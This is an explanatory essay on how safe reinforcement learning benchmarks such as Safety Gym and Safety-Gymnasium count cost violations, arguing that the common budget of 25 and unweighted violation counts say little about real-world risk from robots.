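# What Counting Safety Violations in Simulated Benchmarks Misses About Real Risk

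## How simulated benchmarks count safety violations

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have used the method to build programs that play Go and control robots. Most of the training takes place in simulation, where a robot that drives into a wall does no real damage. In a real building, some of the agent's errors would break things or hurt people. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of the field that tries to develop agents that can learn a task while following safety rules. Researchers measure progress largely on simulated benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks where software counts the moments when the agent breaks a rule. Two of the most widely used are Safety Gym, which OpenAI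 released in 2019, and Safety-Gymnasium, which a group at Peking University built on Safety Gym in 2023.

How much such a total reveals about the danger from a physical robot depends in the first place on what goes into it.

### Reward, cost and budget

A simulated task advances in time steps. At each step the agent receives observations, such as the distance to nearby objects, and picks an action, such as a force on each wheel. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numbers. An episode is one run of the task from reset to end, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the highest average over many episodes.

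Such an algorithm avoids damage only if doing so increases its reward. The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent does something unsafe. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei that introduced Safety Gym, gives two reasons against this. First, designers cannot work out beforehand what size of penalty will produce the level of safety they want. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. Second, a penalty that produces a careful policy by the end of training does not control what the agent does during training.

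They proposed that the field standardise on constrained reinforcement learning instead. Here the environment issues a second number at every step, the cost, and keeps it apart from the reward. Writing r for reward, c for cost and T for the number of steps in an episode, the agent has to

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over episodes and d is the cost budget, which a human chooses. The constraint applies to the average, so a bad episode can hide behind several good ones. The mathematical framework allows other constraints too, for instance on the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some limit, but Safety Gym's experiments use the plain average. The constraint is also a threshold, and an agent already under budget gains nothing in this formula by becoming more careful. Ray and colleagues regard that as the natural shape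 of a safety requirement, on the grounds that there is generally a point beyond which further reductions no longer make a system usefully safer.

The most common way to solve the problem is a Lagrangian method, which subtracts a weighted cost penalty from the agent's objective and adjusts the weight during training. The method raises the weight when the average cost exceeds the budget and lowers it, but never below zero, when the average cost is under the budget.

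### What Safety Gym contains

Safety Gym offers three simulated robots. Point moves on a flat plane and has one actuator for turning and another for driving forwards and backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and a third that rolls freely. Doggo walks on four legs, each with three controls, and is by far the hardest to control. There are three tasks. In Goal the robot drives to a series of target positions, in Button it presses whichever button is currently lit, and in Push it pushes a box into a target area. Each pairing of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe and is used for debugging, level 1 contains some unsafe elements, and level 2 is dense with them. Levels 1 and 2 together make up 18 environments with constraints.

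The unsafe elements are of five kinds:

- Hazards, which are circles marked on the ground. They have no physical substance, and the agent incurs cost by entering them.
- Vases, small blocks that represent fragile objects. Touching or moving one incurs cost.
- Pillars, rigid obstacles that the robot should not touch.
- Buttons, in the Button task, where pressing the wrong one incurs cost.
- Gremlins, objects that move about and that the robot must not touch.

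In the standard environments, the cost of a time step is 1 if the agent does any of these things and 0 otherwise, so hitting a vase while standing in a Hazard still gives a cost of 1. What counts also depends on the environment's settings. For example, hitting the vase in the level 1 Goal task or the single pillar in the level 1 Push task adds no cost. A violation is therefore a time step on which the agent breaks a rule that someone wrote into the environment, even if, as with a Hazard, nothing collides.

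The software rearranges the layout at random at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one safe route. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the budget d at 25, which allows the robot to be in violation for 2.5% of the time on average. They did not derive this budget from any level of acceptable harm. They trained Point and Car for ten million steps and Doggo for a hundred million, and ran each training three times with different random seeds.

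### From step costs to a verdict

Ray and colleagues score a training run by three numbers. The first is the average return, which measures how well the agent does the task. The second is the average cost per episode, which they compare with the budget. The third is the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the total number of time steps. They included the cost rate because they expected robots to do more of their learning in the real world, where a violation during training does as much damage as one afterwards.

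As a small example of how the numbers relate, suppose an episode lasts ten steps, the budget is 3, and the entire training run consists of four episodes, the last two of which represent the finished policy.

| Episode | Cost at each step | Episode cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |

The finished policy has an average episode cost of (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5, which is below the limit of 3, so it counts as satisfying the constraint even though one of its two episodes exceeded the limit. The training run fails because its cost rate is 20 / 40 = 0.5, and staying within the limit on average would have required a rate of at most 3 / 10 = 0.3. In Safety Gym, the corresponding maximum is 25 / 1,000 = 0.025, so a Point robot trained for ten million steps can commit 250,000 violations and still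 meet the standard for the training run as a whole.

Ray and colleagues propose ranking any agent over budget below every agent within it, however high its return. If two agents are within budget and have trained for equally long, one ranks above the other if it does better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other measure. In the real benchmark, an agent with an average cost of 26 therefore ranks below one with an average cost of 24, regardless of any other differences between their policies. Ray and colleagues say that other rules will suit other situations.

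They also describe the choice of cost rate as "potentially controversial". They mainly argue that a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened. They add that equal sums of cost typically correspond to equal amounts of risk, and much depends on that assumption. As a counterargument, they note that a run whose cost fluctuates widely can end with the same cost rate as a steady one, although nobody would prefer the fluctuating run.

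### The 2019 baseline results

The first experiments compared five algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) are standard methods that ignore cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add the adaptive penalty. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) calculates a new penalty at every update. The figures below are averages over all 18 constrained environments, scaled so that PPO equals 1.

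| Algorithm | Return | Violation above budget | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The middle column measures only the excess over 25, so the 0.026 for PPO-Lagrangian means that its overshoot was 2.6% of PPO's, not that the agent broke 2.6% as many rules. Over all of training, PPO-Lagrangian still incurred cost at about a quarter of PPO's rate, and the improvement came with a loss of three quarters of the return.

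The trade-off between safety and return was starker in the Doggo environments. PPO-Lagrangian's overshoot was 0.021 times PPO's, but its return was 0.0, to the precision given. The benchmark reports return beside cost because a four-legged robot that accomplishes nothing can come very close to a perfect safety score. These results are from 2019 and used settings that the authors tuned by hand. The authors warn against reading them as the best that each type of algorithm can do.

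### How Safety-Gymnasium extended the scheme

OpenAI's software depended on a programming interface to its physics engine that was not updated after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite on the current engine. They kept Point, Car and Doggo and added a racing car and a four-legged robot called Ant. They also added tasks for multiple agents, tasks that give the agent only camera images, and tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands, where bending certain finger joints beyond a set angle costs 1 per step. They left the scoring almost unchanged, with a cost limit of 25 and a ranking that favors the highest reward within that limit. In an appendix, they criticize costs of only 0 or 1 for losing information.

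The most important new family of tasks concerns speed. In a velocity task, which has no obstacles, the robot earns reward for running forward, and each step has a cost of 1 if its speed exceeds a fixed limit and 0 otherwise. Because reward and cost conflict so directly, the effect of the constraint is easy to see. The Ant robot trained with plain PPO broke the limit on about 944 of 1,000 steps. With PPO-Lagrangian, it did so on about 5, and its reward fell from 5,900 to 3,222. Ji and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98% and reward by 45% across the velocity tasks.

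Results were less consistent on the navigation tasks inherited from Safety Gym. On the level 1 Goal task, PPO-Lagrangian kept Car within budget, at an average cost of 9.84, but left Point over budget at 37.62. TRPO-Lagrangian did the reverse, with 27.28 for Car and 22.87 for Point. Ji and colleagues, who tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments, link the spread in the navigation results to the greater randomness of those tasks. "Safe" in this sense therefore describes one policy in one environment, and an algorithm that stays within budget with one robot can exceed it with another.

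### What newer suites keep and change

Later suites still separate reward from cost but change most other features. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) uses the engine of the video game Doom, where the agent must act on a first-person view. Longer falls incur higher costs, as do rockets that harm more bystanders. Each of the six environments has its own cost budget, and episodes run for up to 2,100 steps. In separate versions of the environments, any violation has immediate consequences.

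The nine environments in *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) involve industrial planning rather than robots. Tasks include deciding when to switch power stations on and off and how to blend chemical products. The agent incurs a cost if, for example, it changes a generator's output too quickly or lets an inventory run outside its bounds. The same formula therefore covers breaches that would injure nobody directly and breaches that could damage a power grid.

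Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, stayed closer to the original. Their suite has eight robot tasks at three levels of difficulty and keeps the budget of 25. Some costs are 0 or 1, as for exceeding a speed limit, while others are graded, such as the cost that rises as a walking robot's foot lands deeper inside a forbidden zone. The suite runs on graphics processors, at 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium on three tasks that both contain. To check how reliable results from a few seeds are, the team used this speed to train every baseline algorithm 20 times on each level 1 task. The margin of error (half the width of the 95% confidence interval) was about 90% of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 did, because the first three runs happened to agree. The 2019 table also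 used three seeds, which makes its small gaps unreliable, though the large ones, such as the gap between PPO and its Lagrangian version, are probably big enough to trust.

*CRAX* also measures cumulative violation, the average amount by which cost exceeds the budget during training. Unlike cost rate, it ignores cost below the budget. On the task in which a humanoid robot must keep to a speed limit, every constrained algorithm in this comparison finished within budget, but all but one had exceeded it during training, which the final scores don't show.

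The same approach is now used for the large models that control general-purpose robot arms. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction and puts out movements. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes a Lagrangian method that trains such a model inside a learned video simulator. A second network predicts the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step, and the method averages the 16 highest predictions and compares the result with a budget of 0.2. The main evaluation measure is instead safe success, the share of trials in which the robot completes its task without a collision. The number of time steps in contact is secondary. In the simulated setting used for training, where obstacles stand close to the target object, the robot completed its task in 64.5% of trials and did so without a collision in 53.25%, so roughly one success in six involved hitting something.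 The mean predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that this does not establish that the robot will satisfy the underlying constraint in use.

### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety engineers use several terms that the benchmarks use loosely or not at all. *Harm* is injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, such as a moving arm or a flight of stairs next to a wheeled robot's route. The circles that Safety Gym calls Hazards represent hazards of this kind. *Severity* is how bad the harm from an event is or would be. *Exposure* is the amount of operation that an event count covers, in hours, kilometres or trials. *Risk* is the probability of harm combined with its severity.

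If a hospital delivery cart bumps someone's shin once in 1,000 hours and crushes a foot once in 100,000 hours, the crushed foot is a hundred times rarer but may still be the greater risk. Judging this requires both frequencies, the hours of operation they are based on, and some view of how a crushed foot compares with a bruise.

Ray and colleagues start from the same ideas. Citing textbooks and NASA's safety requirements, they write that making a system safe means reducing or avoiding harm, which in practice means staying away from hazards. Their benchmark then replaces the hazard with a rule that software can check at every instant, and measures how often the rule is broken over a simulated exposure. Estimating risk from that frequency would require knowing how often breaking each kind of rule leads to harm and how bad that harm is, and the simulation contains no people who could be injured.

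### Ranking algorithms and vouching for robots

The benchmarks were built to compare safe learning methods, and none of this counts against them for that purpose. Before 2019, research groups tested their methods on different tasks with different procedures, so it was hard to tell which method was better. A shared set of environments with a separate safety score fixes that, and the benefit was immediate. An earlier paper led by Achiam had introduced CPO and found that it enforced constraints better than Lagrangian methods. Ray and colleagues themselves reported the reverse on Safety Gym, where CPO failed to satisfy the constraint in almost every environment while the Lagrangian methods roughly satisfied it.

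Separate scores for task and safety also show when an agent has made up for recklessness with speed, which a combined score would hide. A rule such as "do not strike a human" stays the same whatever the robot is assembling, so a cost function may carry over from one job to another where a reward function would not. Critics answer that a designer can get the cost function wrong too, and Ray and colleagues accept that it is still difficult to specify what one wants when using constraints. Ray and colleagues describe their environments as "inspired by (though not exact simulations of)" practical safety problems in robotics. Ji and colleagues likewise warn that their results may transfer only to a limited extent to complex real-world applications.

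An unrealistic benchmark can still be useful for comparing algorithms. Entering a circle on a simulated floor may be a poor stand-in for real danger, but it is equally poor for both algorithms being tested. The one that earns more reward within the same budget has still shown that it is better at learning under a constraint on those tasks. A claim that a particular robot is safe is absolute rather than comparative, so it has to specify how often the robot will injure someone or break something, how badly, over how many hours of work, and in what surroundings. An average of 24 violations per 1,000 simulated steps ranks a policy above rivals that average 26, but it doesn't provide any of those quantities.

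## What a cost budget says about acceptable risk

A policy that averages 25 violations per 1,000-step episode just passes the usual Safety Gym test, although it is in violation 2.5% of the time. A robot working at that rate would break a rule for 90 seconds of every hour, or 12 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Whether that is tolerable depends on the rule. Being on the wrong side of a painted line for 12 minutes a day might bother nobody, but pressing against people for that long would quickly end the trial.

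Converting the budget into time gives only the total duration of violations. Twenty-five violating steps can be one slow drive across a Hazard or 25 separate knocks against vases, and the benchmark scores both as 25. The budget therefore can't be converted into incidents per hour, which engineers usually use to state how often something dangerous happens.

### How 25 became the usual limit

Safety Gym's environments supply costs but no budget. Ray and colleagues left that choice to "the human designer of the system". In their own experiments, they used a budget of 25 for every constrained run, whatever the robot, task or level.

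Other researchers then adopted the cost limit of 25 along with the tasks. The sample code in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe learning algorithms, sets the limit to 25.0, so anyone who copies the example also copies the limit. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), all the comparison algorithms have a budget of 25 except one that is designed to allow no cost. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) describes Goal tasks rewritten for faster hardware, also with a limit of 25.

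Using the same limit of 25 lets researchers compare new results with seven years of older ones. That is a good reason to keep the limit, but it doesn't make 25 any better supported as a level of risk than it was in 2019.

### The same limit in different tasks

Several experiments suggest that small changes to the budget of 25 can substantially change which algorithms look good. We would not expect this if 25 marked a boundary between safe and unsafe robots.

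*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) compares four algorithms on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Three inferred the safety rule from judgments about which runs were better or safer. The fourth, PPO-Lagrangian, received the true cost and served as a reference. The main experiments set higher limits on average cost for harder tasks, with 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. Li and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a limit of 20 on every task. PPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 4.77 to 1.81 on Push and from 8.96 to 2.62 on Button, and the other three algorithms also lost return on both. The paper describes this as a collapse to near zero, which is a little strong for Push, where its own method kept more than half its return (1.77, down from 3.20).

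In the tasks where a robot must keep to a speed limit, the budget had little effect on return. Raising it from 5 to 20 increased PPO-Lagrangian's return by 7% for one simulated runner, 6% for a humanoid and less than 1% for a two-legged walker.

Li and colleagues conclude that uniform limits are often uninformative, because a limit loose enough for hard tasks doesn't constrain easy ones. Setting limits by difficulty makes sense for testing algorithms, but it is odd as a statement about safety, because a harder task doesn't make a collision less harmful to a bystander. Their three navigation limits correspond to 72, 126 and 144 seconds of violation per hour, so the Button robot, which shares its floor with moving obstacles, may break rules for twice as long as the Goal robot because its job is harder.

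A limit can also be so loose that it tests nothing. In the Car Goal experiments of *Saute RL* (2022), an agent trained with no constraint had an average cost of 19.88, which would have met a budget of 25.

Tomilin and colleagues set the default budgets in *HASARD*, a suite built on the video game Doom, by experiment, aiming to make the tasks hard while leaving some margin for error. They also trained PPO-Lagrangian with a higher and a lower budget on the easiest level of each task. The algorithm stayed close to each limit and earned lower rewards when the limit was stricter. In some tasks, the reward changed out of proportion to the budget.

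### One point or a whole frontier

A result at a single budget is one point on a curve. The return-cost frontier plots the highest return a policy can achieve at each level of permitted cost, so no policy on it can gain return without incurring more cost. Its slope is the extra return the robot gains for one more permitted violation. Tightening the budget therefore sacrifices a lot of return where the curve is steep and almost none where it is flat.

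Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimated this curve for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. A Lagrangian method normally adjusts the weight of the cost penalty during training, but they fixed the weight at 25 values between 0.1 and 10, trained ten policies at each, and plotted the average return and cost at the end of training.

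The shape of the curve differs by task. In Circle, where the robot earns reward for driving in a circle, return drops steeply when the permitted cost falls below about 20 and barely changes above that. In Button, the slope is roughly constant. For Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, the curve is steep below about 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again beyond that. A limit of 25 is therefore near a bend in the curves for Circle and Hopper, but not in the curve for Button.

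Spoor and colleagues also trained ordinary Lagrangian agents at limits of 10 and 25. The results below are for PPO-Lagrangian with the Point robot on level 1 tasks.

| Task | Return at limit 10 | Cost at limit 10 | Return at limit 25 | Cost at limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 42.43 | 9.61 | 41.80 | 19.94 |
| Goal | 6.62 | 9.06 | 22.83 | 25.52 |
| Button | 0.47 | 7.78 | 5.59 | 26.73 |
| Push | 0.59 | 8.88 | 4.38 | 25.35 |

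Tightening the cost limit from 25 to 10 did not reduce the Circle robot's return, but it reduced the Goal robot's return by 71% and the Button robot's by 92%.

The choice of limit also changed which algorithm passed. A variant of PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the penalty with a PID controller, which can respond to the current overshoot as well as the accumulated one. On Button at a limit of 10, the ordinary version passed and the PID version failed, with an average cost of 15.56. At a limit of 25, the PID version passed, with an average cost of 24.85, and the ordinary version failed. The same reversal occurred on Push. Some of these misses are small compared with the differences between training runs, so repeating the experiment might not reproduce every reversal. This is a reason for caution about ranking any agent over budget below every agent within it.

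When a paper reports the whole frontier of return against cost, readers can apply whatever budget they have reason to choose. An operator who could tolerate a cost of 5 would look at a different part of the curve from one who could tolerate 50. *SHAPO* (2026) makes this kind of comparison by varying the initial penalty weight of a Lagrangian method, and shows that the proposed change to training improves the trade-off between return and cost at every setting tried.

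Tracing a full frontier takes a lot of computing time. Each of Spoor and colleagues' runs took about 23 processor-core hours, and each frontier needed 250 runs, or some 5,750 core-hours per task, compared with 230 for ten runs at one budget. As a compromise, they suggest testing at two or three limits per task, some on steep stretches of the curve and some on flat ones. Their recommended limits are 15 and 40 for Goal, 50 and 150 for Button, and 5 and 400 for three of the speed-limit tasks. A robot at a limit of 400 could be speeding for 24 minutes of every hour, which would be an implausible safety standard. Spoor and colleagues chose the limits to show how algorithms behave under different degrees of constraint, not as safety standards.

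Changing the budget doesn't always trace out a frontier. In *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), a Lagrangian agent trained on a racing task with budgets of 15, 25 and 35 exceeded its budget by more when the budget was tighter. Each budget had only one training run, so this is weak evidence about the method in general, but it illustrates that an algorithm may not produce a safer policy when given a tighter budget.

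### From "within budget" to "acceptably safe"

Benchmark papers often mark policies within budget as safe, and a reader can easily slide from there to a claim about a robot. Written out, the inference looks like this:

1. The policy's average cost is at most 25 per episode.
2. Average cost measures risk, so that equal costs mean equal risks.
3. The risk that corresponds to a cost of 25 is acceptable.
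4. Therefore the policy is acceptably safe.

Researchers can check Premise 1 by measurement, but the result is less clear-cut than it looks in a table of averages. On the Goal task at a limit of 25, none of the three methods that Spoor and colleagues tested passed, but two exceeded the limit by only about half a violation. Ji and colleagues found that during training on navigation tasks, PPO-Lagrangian tends to swing between policies far above the limit and far below it, so whether it passes can depend on when training stops. In practice, researchers are often more lenient than the strict rule. Li and colleagues describe PPO-Lagrangian as satisfying its constraints, although its average cost was 20.70 against a limit of 20 on Goal and 36.17 against 35 on Push.

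Premise 2 is plausible within one environment if the mix of violations stays about the same, since a robot that enters the same circles half as often is presumably less dangerous. It fails across environments, because 25 steps slightly above a speed limit and 25 steps in contact with a fragile object have the same cost, but there is no reason to expect the same risk. Even within one environment, the average cost doesn't show how bad the worst episodes are, so some researchers apply the budget to those episodes instead.

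Premise 3 has the least support. To defend it, someone would have to estimate how often a violation leads to an injury. Suppose a budget allows a robot 90 seconds of violation per hour, and the robot uses all of it. If each of those seconds carries a one-in-a-million chance of hurting someone, the robot would injure a person about once in 11,000 hours. If the chance were one in a thousand, it would injure someone about every 11 hours and still be within budget.

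Nothing in the simulation changes at 25 violations, and the 26th is no worse than the 24th, though Ray and colleagues' argument that extra caution eventually stops adding useful safety may well hold for many real requirements. The bends in the return-cost curves mark where further caution starts to reduce the robot's task performance much more, and a policy can reach that point while it is still very dangerous, so a limit placed there may not be safe. Decisions about safety can still take into account what a precaution sacrifices. British law, for example, requires employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, which means weighing the cost of a precaution against the risk it removes, and an employer can't do that without some estimate of the risk.

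### How machine builders set a tolerable level

Engineers who design industrial machinery start from the possible injury and work out how reliable the protective equipment has to be to make the risk tolerable. They call a risk tolerable if people accept it in a given context, based on the values of their society. One widely used method comes from the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems.

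Engineers assess each safety function separately. One example is a laser scanner and control circuit that stop a robot arm when someone comes too close. For each function, the engineer judges whether the hazard it guards against would cause slight, normally reversible injury or serious injury; whether people are exposed to it seldom and briefly, or often or for long periods; and whether a person in danger could realistically avoid the harm. The answers give a required performance level from a to e, and each level corresponds to a range for the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

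| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Judgments that lead to this level |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Slight injury, rare exposure, avoidable |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Slight injury, with either frequent exposure or little chance of avoidance |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Slight injury with both; or serious injury, rare exposure, avoidable |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Serious injury, with either frequent exposure or little chance of avoidance |
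| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Serious injury, frequent exposure, little chance of avoidance |

For example, a robot arm might be strong enough to crush a hand but slow enough for the workers who walk past it every few minutes to step back. Because the injury is serious, exposure is frequent and avoidance is possible, the stopping function needs level d. This means it must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. The designer must also meet rules on things such as redundancy and fault detection.

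The two figures, 90 seconds of violation per hour and one failure in a million hours, measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the benchmarks are absurdly lax. Cost is the share of time a robot spends in violation while everything works as designed, whereas a dangerous failure is an event in which protective equipment loses the ability to do its job. The equipment can fail without anyone getting hurt if a technician finds the fault before anyone walks up to the arm. A policy can also head towards people all day without hurting them if the scanner stops the arm every time.

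The more often a policy steers a robot towards people, the more often the protective stop has to work. Simulated violations could help an engineer estimate how often the stop would be needed, if they predicted this behaviour on the real site and the software counted them as separate events instead of time steps. The engineer still couldn't use them to work out how reliable the stop has to be. That depends on how badly someone could be hurt, how much people are exposed to the hazard and how likely they are to escape it, and a navigation benchmark contains no people for whom to assess these factors.

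The machine builders' method is also partly arbitrary. Each judgment allows only two answers, engineers can disagree about whether a worker could step aside in time, and a committee chose round numbers as the boundaries between levels. The method also requires knowledge of a particular machine in a particular workplace, which the designer of a general benchmark doesn't have. But someone who disputes a required level can trace it to the judgment behind it and argue about that, while the budget of 25 has no comparable judgment behind it.

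### The budget as an experimental setting

Defenders of the benchmarks can accept nearly all of this. They see the budget as an experimental setting, like the number of training steps, that nobody meant as a criterion of tolerable risk. The record supports them. Ray and colleagues left the threshold to the designer, Tomilin and colleagues chose theirs to make the tasks challenging, and Li and colleagues varied theirs to keep the comparison informative. Testing whether an algorithm can hold cost at a prescribed level requires choosing a level, and 25 works as well as 20 or 30 for that purpose.

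This is a good defence of the experiments, but it gives up premise 3 altogether, so nobody can cite a pass at 25 as evidence that a robot's risk is acceptable. It also doesn't settle what value a designer with a real robot should enter for d. Some researchers say the only defensible value is zero.

### Zero violations and limits at every step

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that positive budgets suit costs such as energy use or wear, where a moderate amount does no harm, but that no amount is acceptable if a violation means a collision with a person. They also object that a positive threshold confuses the problem statement with an algorithm setting that researchers tune. They require a total cost of zero instead. Since cost is never negative, an average of zero means violations have zero probability, and good episodes can no longer make up for bad ones.

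Setting d to 0 is not enough to make existing algorithms achieve this. He, Zhao and Liu (2023) found in *AutoCost* that both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian kept violating the constraint in Safety Gym at a limit of zero, even after training had settled. To push the algorithms harder, they then tried negative limits, which no policy can meet. CPO reached zero violations at a limit of −1, but with a large loss of reward. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had at zero.

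Wagner and colleagues use a small example to show how a cost limit of zero can hurt performance. An agent can enter a second state, where one action safely earns a reward and another incurs cost. The best policy is to enter and take the safe action. Early in training, though, the agent sometimes picks the costly action, so the quickest way to reduce cost is to stop entering. An algorithm that always reduces cost as fast as it can, as CPO does when over its limit, learns to stay out and never discovers that it could have entered safely. A robot trained this way might learn to avoid a doorway when it could have learned to go through slowly.

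Their own algorithm requires each update to achieve only a set fraction of the largest cost reduction available, which leaves room to improve at the task. They prove that, with a finite number of states and actions, an idealised version ends up at zero cost with the best reward possible at zero cost. The practical version is an approximation with weaker guarantees. They report "high safety alongside strong task performance" on Safety-Gymnasium, which is a weaker claim than zero violations. They also assume that training takes place where violations do no damage, whereas Ray and colleagues expected more training to move into the real world.

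He et al. instead changed the cost signal. An agent that is penalized only when it breaks a rule gets no warning as it approaches the boundary. They added a second cost, computed by a tiny neural network, and used an evolutionary search to find network settings that led to fewer violations. The resulting agents reached zero violations in all the environments tested, with returns comparable to those of ordinary constrained agents. However, the search requires additional training, because it starts with 50 candidate cost functions and trains two agents to evaluate each one.

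On some tasks, an agent can reach near-zero cost while losing little return. The method in *Saute RL* tracks how much of the budget is left and gives the agent that information. On Car Goal, it cut the average cost from 19.88 to 0.22, while the return fell only from 2.96 to 2.81. At least 99% of episodes had no cost. The rare failures were not small, because the remaining episodes must have had an average cost of at least 22 for the overall average to be 0.22.

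A related proposal is to impose the limit at every time step. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent can break a rule at particular moments and still keep its total for the episode within budget. A limit at every step prevents this but makes training harder. An ordinary Lagrangian method uses one penalty weight for all situations, which, with many local limits, tends to be too high in safe places and too low in dangerous ones. A neural network can supply a separate weight for each situation, but its adjustments lag behind the changing policy and an error in one situation spreads to similar ones, so the policy swings between recklessness and excessive caution. Zhang and colleagues add a further penalty that responds immediately to violations, and train the network towards a calculated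 target. They report better safety and higher returns than earlier methods.

A cost limit of zero has a problem that better algorithms won't fix. Safety engineers don't demand zero risk, and even level e allows some dangerous failures. A zero limit makes sense when every violation is a disaster, but most benchmark rules include a margin, so a robot can clip the edge of a circle or slightly exceed a speed limit without harm. Under a zero limit, one such step fails the policy just as a collision would. The designer no longer has to choose a budget, but still has to decide how wide the circle should be and what the speed limit should be, and those choices now determine how much risk the robot may take.

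## When violations differ in severity

A cost limit, whether 25 or zero, treats all violations as interchangeable. This would be justified if "equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk", as Ray and colleagues assumed when they defended the cost rate.

A robot could reach a cost of 25 by brushing against 25 passers-by for one step each or by pinning one person against a wall for 25 steps. A light touch on a vase adds as much cost per step as a full-speed collision with a moving object.

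Training can make it common for the more dangerous violation to receive the lower count. An agent that incurs cost for each time step in violation has a reason to finish quickly. If a robot needs 20 steps to cross a Hazard at half speed and 10 at full speed, the fast crossing incurs half the cost. If the Hazard represents a corridor with people in it, the fast crossing is probably more dangerous despite its lower count.

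### Graded costs in the source code

Safety Gym's software can grade some violations by severity, but the standard tasks discard this information. In *engine.py*, the file that builds the environments, the default cost of hitting a vase is 1 for each step of contact plus 1 for each metre per second of the vase's speed. Another setting, on by default, then changes every positive cost to 1, which is also documented in the notes for ALF, a reinforcement learning library that can load these environments.

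The cost of entering a Hazard can also be graded. Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom*, a documentation page on fixed objects, defines this cost as a constant multiplied by the difference between the Hazard's radius and the robot's distance from the Hazard's centre. The cost is therefore zero at the edge and rises as the robot moves towards the centre. The table uses Safety Gym's default constants and default radius of 0.3 metres.

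| Event during one time step | Graded cost | Cost in the standard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 cm inside the edge of a Hazard | 0.01 | 1 |
| Robot at the centre of a Hazard | 0.3 | 1 |
| Robot touches a vase, which moves at 0.1 m/s | 1.1 | 1 |
| Robot touches a vase, which moves at 2 m/s | 3 | 1 |
| Robot touches a gremlin at any speed | 1 | 1 |

Safety-Gymnasium's code keeps the switch, again on by default. Its speed-limit tasks have no graded cost. According to its *Safe Velocity* page, the limit is half the highest speed the robot reached once training had converged. A robot moving at twice the limit has four times the kinetic energy of one just above it but incurs the same cost.

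Anyone can turn the switch off to get graded costs, and Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page invites users to change the cost formulas, but the graded costs don't measure severity either. The cost of touching a Gremlin, the object most like a pedestrian, does not depend on speed whether the switch is on or off. The formulas also add depth in metres to speed in metres per second, so barely touching a vase has a cost more than three times that of a step at the centre of a Hazard. Under graded costs, a budget of 25 would allow at least 83 steps inside Hazards.

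Perversely, the vase formula can penalise a slow push more than a fast one. Suppose a robot pushes a vase one metre across the floor. At half the speed, each step has half the speed cost but the push takes twice as many steps, so the total speed cost is the same. The contact cost is 1 per step, so it is higher for the slow push. The fast push therefore has a lower total cost over the episode, unless the vase then slides on a long way by itself.

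### The longest unbroken violation

The string of zeros and ones still contains some of what a total leaves out. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes a metric called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which separates one long violation from many short ones. For each episode, it divides the longest unbroken run of violating steps by the episode's length. A batch consists of the episodes the algorithm collects between two updates, and its score is the highest value among them. EMCC is the average of the batch scores.

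Here are two episodes of ten steps with the same total cost:

| Costs | Total | Longest run | Longest run / length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 | 6 | 2 | 0.2 |

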